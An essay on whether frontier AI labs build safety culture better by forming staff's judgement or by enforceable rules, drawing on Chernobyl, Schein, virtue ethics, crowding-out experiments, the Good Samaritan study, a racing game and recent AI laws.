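# Can AI labs build a safety culture by forming their people rather than by rules?

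## What safety culture, formation and compliance mean

Safety culture is the set of shared assumptions and habits that determine how much weight an organisation gives to safety when safety conflicts with its other goals. The term comes from nuclear power, and writers on AI risk have since adopted it. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) warns that AI developers could suffer accidents like the Chernobyl and Challenger space shuttle disasters, particularly if they lack a strong safety culture. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) lists safety culture among the evidence that a developer of high-risk AI could give a regulator.

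That leaves open how a frontier AI lab (a company that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models) could build a safety culture. One answer is to form the people who work there, shaping their judgement and habits until they act well without being told to. Another is to write rules, check whether staff follow them and punish those who don't. Others think neither will do much until the organisation changes who can stop a launch, what managers earn bonuses for and how bad news reaches senior leaders. All of this concerns the people who build AI systems, not the character that developers try to train into the models.

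### Where the term comes from

The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, an expert panel that advises the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), coined "safety culture" in its 1986 report on the Chernobyl accident. The term spread before its meaning was clear, and the panel defined it in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991) as the set of characteristics and attitudes in organisations and individuals which ensures that nuclear plant safety issues, as an overriding priority, "receive the attention warranted by their significance". The agency's 2016 wording, which ICRPaedia's *Safety culture* (2019) reproduces, covers protection and safety in general.

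Under this definition, safety culture is something a plant either achieves or lacks. Many people use the term more loosely. RSSB's *What is safety culture?*, a guide for the British rail industry, lists four definitions, including "the way we do things around here", and treats none as universal. The looser sense suits a comparison of companies better, because every lab then has a safety culture and we can ask what it is like.

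The panel later partly changed its mind about the accident. The staff had planned a test at 700 megawatts of thermal power, but they could not get the reactor back up to that level, so they altered the test on the spot and ran it at 200. In 1986 the panel relied on Soviet accounts in which the operators had broken many rules. By 1992, when it published a second IAEA report, some of those rules had turned out not to exist. No document had forbidden running the reactor continuously below 700 megawatts or running all eight coolant pumps at once. The design was also worse than the panel had known, because under some conditions the emergency shutdown rods could speed up the reaction as they went in. Engineers had seen this at another plant, Ignalina, in 1983. The chief engineering organisation then told the other plants that it would restrict how far operators could withdraw the rods, but it never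 did so.

The panel still faulted the operators, who "did not stop and think". But it now found that safety culture was also deficient among the designers and regulators, and that many sound requirements had existed in regulations that nobody enforced. The accident that gave the field its vocabulary therefore doesn't settle whether formation, rules or organisational change matters most. Supporters of formation can cite the staff who pressed on, supporters of rules can cite the lack of enforcement, and supporters of organisational change can cite the warning that nobody acted on.

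### Culture, climate and what lies under them

In *Organizational Culture and Leadership*, the management scholar Edgar Schein (2010) sorted culture into three levels by how visible they are, which can help show where to look for a lab's safety culture. Artifacts are what a visitor can see and hear, such as the office, the organisation chart, routine behaviour and the published list of values. Espoused beliefs and values are the principles that members say they follow. Underlying assumptions, which Schein regarded as the essence of culture, are beliefs that members take so much for granted that acting on any others seems inconceivable.

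Suppose a researcher at a lab is finishing the tests on a new model the night before its launch. The score on a test for dangerous capabilities is far above last week's, which may be real or may be a bug in the test code. A proper rerun would take a day, the launch is at nine in the morning, and nobody else has seen the score. The lab's artifacts include a pre-launch checklist, and its espoused values include a promise to hold back any model that isn't ready. But what the researcher does probably depends more on a belief that nobody there has written down. That belief might be that people delay launches for results like this, or that the launch date is fixed and the checklist is a formality.

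Schein argues that such beliefs form through repetition. A leader proposes something, the group tries it, and after enough successes the members forget that it was ever open to debate. Groups can learn bad lessons in the same way. A lab that launches several times despite odd results, and comes to no harm, will come to believe that odd results are noise. An organisation's stated values can also come to differ from the behaviour it rewards. Hewlett-Packard said it valued teamwork, but engineers in its computer division found that they had to be competitive and political to get ahead.

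Safety climate is what staff say in surveys about how seriously the organisation takes safety. It is the usual measurable stand-in for culture, and Schein classed it as an artifact, a product of the culture's underlying assumptions. Schein (2014), in *National and Occupational Culture Factors in Safety Culture*, a draft for an IAEA meeting, complained that most culture questionnaires cover only how employees feel about their organisation. Schein preferred group interviews. A colleague of Schein's asks workers to name some important rules of the job, then whether it is ever all right to break one, and why. The reasons they give are the revealing part. In one case in New York, workers didn't wear safety glasses in manholes on a hot day because the glasses steamed up and they couldn't see their work, though they might well have sincerely favoured eye protection in a survey.

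The IAEA panel was more hopeful about surface signs than Schein, who thought it dangerous to infer assumptions from artifacts alone. The panel assumed that intangible attitudes lead naturally to tangible behaviour that an outsider can check. It also expected every manager to reply "But this is what we do already", so it drew up questions, such as whether staff follow procedures strictly even when a quicker method is available, and whether they stop and think when something unforeseen happens. The panel and Schein disagree less than they seem to, because the panel's better questions are about moments when safety requires giving something up, and people's stated values and underlying assumptions would lead them to act differently. An outsider learns a good deal more from a launch that the lab delayed over an ambiguous number than from a long checklist.

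Schein also questioned whether a whole organisation has a single safety culture, since executives, engineers and operators each bring assumptions about safety from their own occupations. In an AI lab, those who train models, those who sell them and those who test them could easily differ in the same way.

### Formation

Formation is the lasting shaping of a person's judgement, habits and sense of duty by teaching, practice, example and membership of a group. Aristotle held in *The Nicomachean Ethics* that people become just by doing just actions, much as they become builders by building. Medical educators apply the idea today as professional identity formation, the process through which a trainee comes to think, feel and act as a member of the profession. Cooke, Irby and O'Brien argued in *A Summary of Educating Physicians* that it should be the backbone of medical education, after a study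 that included eleven US medical schools.

Formation begins with selection, and the IAEA panel wanted plant operators to consider a person's attitude to safety when hiring and promoting. Instruction comes next. The panel wanted it to cover the consequences of mistakes as well as procedures, since people who don't understand a risk may give it too little attention. The third step is practice. A researcher who has reported forty small anomalies does not have to work out from scratch what to do about the next one.

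Trainees also copy their seniors' habits, good and bad. Cooke and colleagues warned that the implicit messages in a programme can distort or subvert the professional development it aims at. The usual name for this is the hidden curriculum, which is what trainees learn from how seniors behave and what the institution rewards, rather than from formal teaching. If a lab's ethics course praises caution but its most admired engineer accepts odd results without checking them, new staff will probably follow the engineer. When formation goes well, trainees develop a professional identity in which reporting odd results is part of being a competent researcher rather than an imposition.

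On the eve of the launch, then, formation relies on the researcher's practical wisdom, the ability to see what a particular situation requires when no rule settles it. It doesn't require anyone to be watching or to have foreseen this particular number. Participants in *Professional Identity Formation in Clinical Medical Education*, among them medical students in Türkiye, described something close to this when they spoke of reconciling patients' needs, the demands of the health system, ethical principles and their own values in everyday practice. The drawback is that formation provides no backup if the researcher is exhausted, poorly formed or eager to launch.

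Formation can also make people conform too much. In *Being, becoming, and belonging*, Sternszus, Steinert and colleagues (2024) revised an influential model of professional identity formation that several of them had helped to write. They found in newer literature that some trainees experience the process as assimilation towards a dominant group, and that some suppress parts of themselves to "get by". They now want trainees to examine a profession's norms critically as well as absorb them. A lab has a practical reason to want this too, because a newcomer who has absorbed all its habits, including shipping on time, will find it harder to notice when one of those habits is causing a problem.

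### Compliance regimes

A compliance regime combines written rules with monitoring and penalties, and either a company or a legislature can set one up. A lab's safety framework, its published policy on which dangerous capabilities trigger which safeguards, might require staff to send any test score above some threshold to a safety committee before launch. To detect violations, the lab could log every test run, have an auditor compare the logs with the launch report, and open a confidential line for colleagues who notice a discrepancy. The penalty could be a lost bonus or dismissal, or a fine if a legislature wrote the rule.

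The US federal sentencing guidelines for organisations contain a well-known template for compliance programmes. The 2013 guidelines call for monitoring and auditing to detect criminal conduct, a way for staff to report it without fear of retaliation, and both incentives and discipline (U.S. Sentencing Commission, 2013). An effective programme counts in a company's favour when a court assesses its culpability, an approach the U.S. Sentencing Commission (2022) calls "carrot and stick".

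In this regime, the researcher reports the odd result because they expect to get caught hiding it. Someone who considers only their own interest will report if the chance of detection, multiplied by the cost of the penalty, exceeds the gain from keeping quiet. If dismissal would cost the researcher $200,000 and the chance of discovery is one in a hundred, the expected penalty is $2,000, which a launch bonus could easily exceed. At a one-in-two chance of discovery, the expected penalty rises to $100,000. The regime also depends on somebody having written the right rule, since a score that jumps overnight but stays just under the threshold breaks no rule.

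The IAEA panel called the use of penalties a delicate balance. It accepted discipline for gross negligence and repeated deficiency, but told managers never to apply sanctions in a way that encourages people to conceal errors. If the odd number comes from the researcher's own bug, harsh penalties give them a reason to delete it.

These documents separate compliance and culture less than arguments about the two do. Tarun's *APPENDIX 11. United States sentencing guidelines* reprints the US guideline, whose opening clause requires a company to detect crime and also to "promote an organizational culture that encourages ethical conduct". The IAEA panel, which started from culture, called good practices essential but said they are not enough if people apply them mechanically.

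### Norms

Institutional norms lie between the two. They are unwritten expectations that colleagues enforce through approval and disapproval. In *A Grammar of Institutions*, the political scientists Crawford and Ostrom separated rules from norms and shared strategies, mainly by whether there is an "or else". "Report anomalies before launch or lose your access to the test systems" is a rule, while "People here report anomalies" is a norm. *The Grammar of Institutions* (2008), a later paper on their scheme, objects that one can always assume some "or else" outside routine behaviour. That seems true of workplaces, where a researcher who holds up a launch over what proves to be a bug may keep full pay and still find that nobody wants them on the next project. In practice, rules and norms differ in who enforces them and whether anyone wrote them down.

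A norm leads a researcher to report an odd result if they care what the team will think and expect the team to find out. It requires no threshold or auditor. New staff learn it by watching others, as in formation, but feel it as outside pressure, as with a rule. A norm can also discourage reporting. Schein's quick test for a group's norms is to watch how it socialises newcomers and what it punishes immediately. If the last person to wake a manager at midnight over a false alarm became a running joke, the team's norm is to keep quiet.

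### What counts as success

Four kinds of conduct matter most in a lab: reporting anomalies, refusing to skip a test, delaying a launch and objecting to a superior. The launch-eve case could call for all of them within a few hours. The researcher reports the number. A manager suggests launching without the rerun, and the researcher refuses to sign off. Someone with authority then has to move the date, and if that person won't, the researcher has to object to someone who decides their pay. The acts get harder as the night goes on, and a programme that makes people good at reporting may do nothing for their willingness to object. Schein described subordinates in some cultures who put protecting a superior's face before solving the problem. They stay silent about a plan that is bound to fail and may afterwards blame bad luck.

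One can judge any programme that aims at such conduct at four levels.

| Level | What an evaluator looks at | The launch-eve case |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Whether staff understand the risks and procedures | The researcher knows what the score might mean and whom to tell |
| Attitudes | What staff say they value or would do | The researcher says in a survey that they would report it |
| Conduct | What staff do | The researcher reports it that night |
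| Harm avoided | Whether accidents become rarer or less severe | The lab finds a real danger and fixes it before release |

Success at one level does not show success at the next, because something new can go wrong at each step. A researcher may know the reporting procedure well and still think it pointless. Aristotle compared people who theorise about virtue without practising it to patients who listen attentively to their doctor but follow none of the doctor's orders.

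Attitudes are also an unreliable guide to conduct. In *Commencing Character*, Lamb et al. compared 31 students on a university character course with 49 controls and found significant differences on seven of the 16 virtues that the course targeted. The students reported on themselves before and after, so the results are some evidence of how they saw themselves, but they cannot distinguish a student who became more honest from one who learned to describe honesty better. The psychologists Hartshorne and May had earlier tested conduct directly by giving schoolchildren chances to cheat, and they could not predict from a child's behaviour in one activity whether the child would cheat in another. They concluded that urging honesty or discussing its ideals "has no necessary relation to the control of conduct", a passage quoted in Christian Scholar's Review's *Avoiding the Academic Tendency to Generalize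 about Virtue*. Results like theirs have been used to support situationism, the view that circumstances predict conduct better than character does. The article draws a milder lesson, that education in virtue must be specific. If so, a lab that wants anomalies reported should have its staff practise reporting them rather than rely on a general course on integrity.

Good conduct may not prevent an accident. Engineers reported the control rod problem after Ignalina, but the reactor at Chernobyl still had the same fault three years later. A clean safety record also doesn't prove that people behaved well. After the Challenger disaster, the physicist Richard Feynman wrote, in a passage that Wasil and colleagues quote, that the absence of a catastrophe so far doesn't guarantee that a danger won't cause one next time, unless people completely understand the danger. The accidents that AI labs most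 want to prevent are also too rare to count, so an evaluator comparing two labs' programmes will usually have to assess conduct instead of accidents.

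## The case for forming people

Supporters of formation usually accept the need for rules, but they think rules work only as well as the people who apply them. They think a lab that perfects its thresholds and audits but neglects its researchers' judgement will be poorly prepared for situations the rules don't cover. The theory comes from moral philosophy, mostly from Aristotle and his modern followers, and several writers have applied it to people who build AI.

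### Virtue as trained habit

In this tradition, a virtue is a settled disposition to act well, which includes noticing when a situation calls for it. Griffin, Green and Welie (2024), in *The ethical wisdom of AI developers*, stress that people must practise a virtue deliberately to acquire it. Someone who wants to become fair has to decide to be fair in all their dealings, study what fairness requires and find others who are trying to do the same. Eventually, doing the right thing at the right time and in the right way becomes a habit.

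A habit of reporting everything wouldn't be enough, because a researcher who had it would constantly interrupt managers over trivial problems. Aristotle held that each virtue lies between two failings, as courage lies between cowardice and rashness, and there is no formula for finding the right point. That takes practical wisdom. The day before a launch, it means distinguishing a score that justifies a day's delay from one that a glance at the test code would explain. Researchers presumably learn the difference much as doctors learn which chest pains are serious, by seeing many cases alongside more experienced colleagues.

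In *After Virtue*, the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre distinguishes practices, which are shared activities with "internal" goods, from institutions, which are formal organisations that pursue goods external to those activities (Angier, 2023). Testing a model for dangerous capabilities is plausibly a practice. Its internal good is finding out what the model can do, which requires doing the work well. The lab is an institution, which needs money and status and hands them out as rewards. MacIntyre thought that no practice survives for long without an institution to sustain it, but that without justice, courage and truthfulness "practices could not resist the corrupting power of institutions".

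If MacIntyre is right, better management can't entirely remove the pressure on the researcher. The lab needs revenue to pay for its tests, so somebody there will always have a reason to want a convenient result. The result can be trusted only if the people producing it care about getting it right. This seems to me the deepest reason to care about formation, but it is also a reason to worry about relying on it, because those people depend on the lab for their salaries and computers and have to stay honest despite that.

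### Whose virtues?

Writers on AI have proposed several lists of virtues for practitioners. *Building the ethical AI framework of the future* (2026) names honesty (resisting deceptive claims about models), humility (admitting uncertainty about what models can do) and prudence (foreseeing new risks). The philosopher Shannon Vallor calls virtues suited to a technological age "technomoral virtues", and Hagendorff (2020), in *AI virtues*, gives civility, courage, humility and magnanimity as examples.

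Hagendorff's framework is more systematic. Hagendorff starts from reviews of AI ethics guidelines and asks which character trait would lead a practitioner to satisfy each principle without being told to. For example, an honest person will tend to be open about mistakes, which covers the principle of transparency. Four traits cover all the principles: justice, honesty, responsibility and care. Hagendorff then adds two "second-order" virtues, because people often fail to act on the values they hold. Prudence is the ability to spot one's own biases and excuses. Fortitude is the strength to hold out against peers, bosses and deadlines. In one of Hagendorff's examples of fortitude, which is very close to the launch-eve case, managers want a risky product on the market as fast as possible and someone insists on piloting it first.

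To cultivate these traits, Hagendorff recommends discussion groups, rehearsals of fictitious dilemmas and public commitments. But the list also includes less time pressure and managers who set a good example, so even an advocate of virtue ethics wants to change the organisation. *The Socratic Dialogue as a Method for Virtue Ethics in AI* (Wilders, Martínez de Rituerto de Troya and Dobbe, 2025) describes a trial of the framework in a structured discussion with seven participants at a bank. It reports that they came to a more refined understanding of the virtues, but this doesn't show whether they later acted differently.

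An obvious objection to forming people is that someone has to choose the virtues. Hagendorff's come from guidelines written by companies, governments and scientists, so they reflect those groups' priorities, and safety is just one of 19 items listed under care. Two researchers could have all six virtues and still disagree about a launch, because one thinks delay would deprive sick people of a useful tool and the other thinks the model is dangerous. A lab could also sincerely teach its staff that the responsible thing is to launch before a less careful competitor does. Hagendorff answers the charge that his choice is arbitrary by saying that every ethical theory has arbitrary foundations. Even if that is right, it doesn't help a lab decide what to teach.

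A more modest answer is to form people around conduct that both researchers could endorse, such as reporting the score and refusing to skip the rerun. They can disagree about how dangerous AI is and still agree that the person deciding on the launch should see the number. Even then, a programme could easily train the wrong trait. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* describes formation in the virtues as uneven, with most attention going to prudence and little to fortitude. A researcher who is prudent but lacks fortitude will understand what the score might mean but say nothing when the manager suggests launching anyway.

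### Rules can't foresee everything

The argument from new situations is the simplest of the three main arguments for formation:

1. A rule can give specific instructions only for situations that its authors could describe in advance.
2. Frontier research keeps producing situations that nobody described in advance.
3. So somebody has to judge what to do in them, and the lab's safety depends partly on how well that person judges.

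There is some evidence that developers already work this way. In 2022 Griffin and colleagues interviewed 40 AI developers and asked whether, in the previous five years, their work on a model or its data had ever left them unsure which choice was ethical. Twenty-seven said yes, ten said no, and the other three weren't asked. When discussing where they had gone or would go for help, 15 mentioned colleagues, 11 mentioned management and nine said there was nowhere to go. Nobody mentioned a code of ethics, although nearly 100 such codes exist for AI. A roboticist said that without explicit guidelines, "it's up to the developers to think [about] the best way".

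The interviewers recruited these developers on LinkedIn, from industries including farming, insurance and health care, so the developers may not resemble researchers at frontier labs. Their answers also don't show that forming people is the remedy. An advocate of better rules could say these developers needed a usable code and a number to call.

Robin Phillips, in an essay for Mere Orthodoxy, uses the case of Stanislav Petrov to argue that rules and procedures "will never save us". Petrov was the officer on duty in 1983 when a Soviet early-warning system wrongly reported five incoming American missiles. He had learned in training that a real first strike would be far larger, and he treated the alarm as false. Phillips credits his prudence and courage. But we know about Petrov because his judgement was correct. The operators at Chernobyl also used their judgement when the reactor didn't reach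 the planned power, and no document forbade what they did next. The two cases suggest that it matters a great deal who is on duty, as supporters of formation believe, but they give no reason to think that people who depart from the plan usually get it right.

I think the best objection is that a rule can assign a decision without foreseeing the situation. "If a score changes sharply overnight, two people outside the launch team decide whether to rerun the test" covers bugs and dangers that its author never imagined. It also takes the decision away from someone who is tired and has a bonus at stake. Still, a researcher has to recognise the change as sharp and resist explaining it away, and the two outsiders have to judge well. So the argument for forming people shows that a lab needs some people with good judgement, but not that it should rely on everyone having it.

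An outsider would also find it hard to check whether a lab's people are well formed. An auditor can compare a score with a threshold, but cannot easily tell whether a researcher who let an odd result pass was wise, lucky or negligent. Griffin and colleagues, who support the virtue approach, concede that practical wisdom is difficult to measure. An auditor could sample past anomalies and ask what staff did about each one and why. That would at least test conduct, although it would miss any anomaly that nobody recorded. Without such a record, a regulator deciding before a launch whether to trust a lab could give little weight to its claim that its people are well formed.

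### Box-ticking

David Manheim, who writes about AI risk, makes a different argument, which would apply even if the rules covered every case:

1. People can usually satisfy the wording of a safety rule while defeating its purpose.
2. People who don't care about safety will do so when it suits them.
3. So safety rules achieve little unless enough of the people following them care about safety.

Manheim points to fraudulent companies that go through audits and to car manufacturers that cheated on emissions tests. A researcher in a lab might similarly rerun a borderline test until the score falls below the threshold, then file the last run. If the rule requires only a final score, the researcher has complied. Manheim thinks that audits, standards and risk analysis can help people who do care about safety reach the level they want. The argument is about what makes rules work, so it does not support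 replacing a lab's rules with good intentions.

A supporter of enforcement will answer that a better rule would require the researcher to file every run, so that an auditor could compare the report with the computer logs. That would stop this trick, but Manheim's point is that the researcher knows the tests better than the auditor and can look for another trick. How well the auditor can keep up is an empirical question, and the answer probably differs a lot between checking that a test took place and checking that it was a good test.

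The harder problem for Manheim's side is time. Phillips says that virtue takes a lifetime of good habits, whereas a lab may need its new staff to behave well within months. The obstacles Manheim describes make the wait look even longer. People in other industries pay attention to safety partly because they regularly face the risks or suffer from the failures themselves, but most of the risks from AI are rare, lie in the future or fall on other people. Most safety cultures also grow out of routines, such as checklists and drills, that deal with known dangers and don't fit many AI risks well. And AI researchers and companies inherited their habits from universities, where few researchers worry about risks from their work, and from start-ups that prize speed.

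This is a serious problem for an approach that relies on practice, because researchers who ignore odd scores and see no harm result are practising the wrong habit. Labs can shorten the process by hiring people who already care about safety, which Manheim says AI companies aren't doing, and by giving staff experience through exercises in which they try to make a system fail. They can also make it easier for staff who already care about safety to act on it. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) warns against treating safety culture like an operating system that can be installed, and describes it as what makes certain actions legitimate, such as a junior pilot overriding a senior one. If a lab's researchers are staying silent because they think they have no right to object, giving them that right could work much faster than improving their characters.

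### When a penalty replaces a duty

The last argument says that enforcement can do damage even when people obey the spirit of the rules:

1. Many people do the right thing partly out of a sense of duty.
2. A penalty can lead them to see the duty as a transaction, in which they may pay and do as they like.
3. If the loss of duty outweighs the fear of the penalty, the penalty makes conduct worse.

Economists call the second step crowding out. The best-known evidence comes from *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000), which followed ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks in 1998. The centres closed at 4 p.m., and a teacher had to stay whenever a parent was late. For the first four weeks, the researchers only counted late pick-ups. Six randomly chosen centres then announced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for delays of ten minutes or more, to be added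 to the monthly bill of 1,400 shekels. The other four changed nothing. Twelve weeks later, the six centres dropped the fine without explaining why.

| Average late pick-ups per centre per week | Before the fine (weeks 1–4) | During the fine (weeks 5–16) | After the fine (weeks 17–20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

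Lateness doubled at the centres with the fine and stayed high after it ended. One explanation is that parents had felt bad about imposing on a teacher, and the fine turned the teacher's time into something they could buy. But Gneezy and Rustichini also offer an explanation that doesn't involve duty. The contract didn't say what would happen to parents who were often late, so they may have feared something serious, such as losing their child's place. They then learned from the fine that the worst consequence was 10 shekels. This easily explains why lateness stayed high in the last four weeks, after the fine was removed, since parents wouldn't forget what they had learned. The duty explanation needs an extra assumption, "Once a commodity, always a commodity". Gneezy and Rustichini said that their data couldn't settle which explanation was right. If fear of something worse had kept parents punctual,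 the study is a warning against small penalties and provides almost no evidence about duty.

There are also doubts about the data. The economist Ariel Rubinstein, whom *Revenge of the Game Theorist* quotes, complained that nobody had tried to control the accuracy of the research assistants' records and that the authors didn't let him talk to the teachers. In *freakonomics asks why is there so much fraud in academia* (2024), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, Nick Brown found it hard to believe that the number of children at each centre never changed. One reader replied that the paper gives only one enrolment figure for each centre. Another linked to a rough draft, apparently never published, of a second experiment in which the authors addressed Rubinstein's concerns about measurement.

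Readers of the post also discussed a later online survey about a similar day-care case. Respondents said they would be late less often if there were a fine and would go back to their old behaviour once it ended. But people are poor judges of what they would do, and a parent who expects a fine to deter them may still decide, on a busy afternoon, that being late is worth 10 shekels.

The wider literature supports crowding out more strongly than this one study can. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes (2012), in *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences*, reviewed 50 experiments and found that incentives often weakened people's moral or social motives and less often strengthened them. They suggest that an incentive can reveal that the person imposing it is selfish or distrustful, signal that the situation calls for calculating costs, or make people feel controlled. The first or last of these effects may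 explain what happened after the Boston Fire Department replaced unlimited paid sick leave with a 15-day limit in December 2001. Ten times as many firefighters called in sick on Christmas and New Year's Day as the year before. The department cancelled their holiday bonuses, and the next year total sick days rose from 6,432 to 13,431.

Incentives can also work alongside duty. *La construction d'une sanction* (Deschamps and Pénin, 2014) studies the French town of Asnières-sur-Seine, which began fining parents for late pick-ups at its 32 children's centres in 2013. Late pick-ups fell from about 159 a month to 96. The town consulted parents first and justified the fine by the trouble lateness caused staff. The fine rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the town could exclude a child as a last resort. We can't tell which feature mattered, because the town introduced them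 all together and the study compares one year with the next. The threat of exclusion alone might explain the difference from Haifa, since no parent could conclude that a fine was the worst that could happen.

Timing may matter as well. In an experiment in *Fines vs. Fees* (Teixeira, 2024), participants could take money from another person. They took significantly less when they had to pay a charge beforehand, but a fine of the same size afterwards had no significant overall effect. Kranton (2021), reviewing Bowles's *The Moral Economy*, reports its conclusion that policy makers who consider how incentives and social norms interact can make them reinforce each other.

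Hagendorff cites the Haifa study in arguing that ethics programmes built on simple rewards, sanctions and monitoring are "very likely to fail". That claim goes well beyond the evidence, which counts against small, unexplained penalties much more than against penalties in general. A lab that fined researchers $500 for an unreported anomaly would repeat the Haifa experiment. It would do better to involve researchers in writing the rule, explain whom a hidden result could hurt, and dismiss only those who deliberately conceal one.

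## The case for enforceable rules

Supporters of enforceable rules argue that good people are not enough. A conscientious researcher working to a deadline can miss an odd score, a careless rival can overtake a conscientious lab, and a regulator can't reliably tell which labs are conscientious. Supporters can still accept that somebody in the lab has to notice the odd score, and that a badly designed penalty can do more harm than good.

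### Good people in a hurry

In *From Jerusalem to Jericho*, the psychologists Darley and Batson (1973) studied what makes people stop for a stranger in trouble. They asked 40 students at Princeton Theological Seminary to walk to another building and record a short talk. Some were to discuss the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which a traveller helps a wounded man after a priest and a Levite have walked past him. The rest were to discuss jobs for seminary graduates. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in an alley doorway, coughing and groaning.

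Before each student set off, an assistant said something to make them feel more or less hurried.

| What the assistant said | Students who offered help |
|---|---|
| It will be a few minutes before they're ready | 5 of 8 (63%) |
| They're ready, so please go over | 10 of 22 (45%) |
| You're late | 1 of 10 (10%) |

(The counts follow from the percentages and averages that Darley and Batson published.) The students' answers to a questionnaire about their religious outlook did not predict who would help. The topic of the talk did not make a significant difference either, and several times a student on the way to speak about the Good Samaritan stepped over the man.

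Experiments like this led some philosophers to doubt that people have broad character traits. Gilbert Harman argued in 1999 that people are too quick to explain conduct by character, and that there may be no such thing as character in the ordinary sense. John Doris, in *Lack of Character* (2002), allowed for narrow traits, so that someone might be reliably honest in exams without being honest in general. He thought people should trust their characters less and take more care over the situations they get into. For example, someone tempted to have an affair would do better to decline a dinner invitation from the person they are attracted to than to accept and count on staying faithful.

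In the launch-eve case, the nine o'clock launch puts the researcher in a hurry, as the assistant did by saying "you're late". If Doris is right, the lab should worry less about whether its researcher is a careful person and more about the deadline. A rule could remove the hurry, for instance by forbidding any launch within a day of an unexplained change in a dangerous-capability score. Situationism therefore supports rules only where they change the situation, and a rule that merely required the researcher to be careful would have no more effect than the parable did.

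One reply from virtue theorists is Christian Miller's argument that most people have neither virtues nor vices but mixed traits, which lead them to help in some circumstances and not in others. He takes the experiments to show that virtue is rare, which would not have surprised Aristotle, and that people can still work towards it. This is a good defence of virtue ethics, but it does little to reassure a lab, because most of a company's thousand employees will have mixed traits and the company needs them to behave well this year.

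Another reply is that the hurried students may have had a good motive. The experimenter was depending on them to arrive, and Darley and Batson wrote that "conflict, rather than callousness" could explain why the students didn't stop. In interviews afterwards, almost all the hurried students said the man might have needed help, but many apparently hadn't realised this while they were near him. Similarly, a researcher at a lab who lets an odd score pass at midnight may be trying not to let the team down, or may not see that there is a decision to make.

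People have also drawn conclusions from the experiment that it can't support. The researchers observed each student only once, so the results can't show whether the same person would behave consistently over time. Only ten students were in the hurried group. Of the students preparing to discuss the parable, 53% helped, compared with 29% of the others, but as the psychologist Anthony Greenwald objected in 1975, a study this small could easily fail to confirm even a gap that large. The results therefore don't justify concluding that moral reminders do nothing. They better support the conclusion that time pressure, which is heavy in a lab close to a launch, can change what decent people do.

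### When the careful lab loses

Competition is a problem even for a lab whose staff are careful under pressure. Suppose two labs each choose to be careful or fast, with the payoffs below. The numbers are illustrative, and Lab A's payoff comes first.

| | Lab B is careful | Lab B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A is careful** | 5, 5 | 1, 7 |
| **Lab A is fast** | 7, 1 | 3, 3 |

If lab B is careful, lab A gets a payoff of 7 by being fast and 5 by being careful. If B is fast, A gets 3 by being fast and 1 by being careful. A therefore gets 2 more by being fast, whatever B does. The same holds for B, so both labs go fast and get 3 each, although each would get 5 if both were careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

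Lab A's people might have a conscience, so that they feel guilty when they cut corners. If that guilt counts as a loss of more than 2, it outweighs the gain from speed, and A is careful whatever B does. If both labs have such a conscience, both are careful, each gets 5, and no regulator is needed. This is the best outcome that supporters of formation can hope for. But if only A has one, A is careful and gets 1, while B is fast and gets 7. B will then have more money for computers and salaries in later rounds, so labs like B will make up more of the market.

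A penalty above 2 for going fast, applied to both labs, makes both careful without relying on anyone's conscience. Going fast then brings a lab less than 5 against a careful rival and less than 1 against a fast one, so being careful is better in either case. Both labs get 5 and neither is penalized. The penalty has to bind both labs, because a penalty on A alone leaves A with 1, just as a conscience in A alone did. If the regulator catches a fast lab only one time in four, the penalty must exceed 8 to have the same effect.

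Conscience can also lead a lab to race. Suppose cutting corners troubles Lab A's staff enough to lower its payoff by 3, but they believe A would handle a powerful model more safely than Lab B would. For them, letting a reckless B get ahead is a harm that lowers A's payoff by 4. If A expects B to go fast, its payoff is now 1 − 4 = −3 from being careful and 3 − 3 = 0 from going fast. So A races, and its staff can sincerely regard racing as their duty.

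If B feels the same way about A, each lab will be careful only if it trusts the other to be careful too. Without that trust they race and get 0 each, less than the 3 that two labs with no conscience would get. Each lab can believe it would be the safer winner, though at most one can be right. Staff who care more about keeping AI out of reckless hands will push harder to win, so strengthening their sense of duty may make the race worse. A penalty can still stop the race, but the penalty now has to exceed 3.

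Unlike these two, real labs compete for years, so they can respond to each other's conduct, and customers may avoid a lab that has an accident. Either could make caution profitable without a law. But a lab can respond only to conduct it can see, which is one reason to want mandatory reporting. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) argue that requiring developers to report safety test results could deter them from speeding up at the expense of safety and give the less cautious ones a reason to invest in safety.

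### What the law asks of labs

An outsider can't inspect a researcher's motives, but can ask for documents, test results and proof that a lab met a deadline. Regulators in other dangerous industries demand more. In the US, designers of nuclear reactors must show that they expect core damage less than once in 10,000 years. Wasil and colleagues want developers of high-risk AI to meet a similar burden of proof, and suggest, as an illustration, a limit of 1 in 100,000 on the risk that AI leads to major harm from biological weapons. Nobody can yet estimate an AI model's risk that precisely. Current laws mainly require labs to write down how they manage risk and report what goes wrong, which is easier to check.

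The EU's AI Act requires all providers of general-purpose models to document them and to have a copyright policy. Providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale risks specific to those models, and report serious incidents. A voluntary Code of Practice sets out one way to comply, but providers can choose another, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission's powers to enforce them began a year later. Those powers include evaluating models and restricting access to the market, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

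California's SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reprints, requires a large developer to write, publish and comply with its own safety framework. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the developer sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and manages risks from models that only its own staff use. The developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a model. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The EU and California both protect some insiders who report danger.

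| | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Which developers | Providers of general-purpose models, with more duties for the most advanced (presumed above 10²⁵ training operations) | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with more duties if revenue exceeds $500 million |
| Decision to release | Under the Code, only if the lab finds the systemic risks acceptable | The lab follows its own framework |
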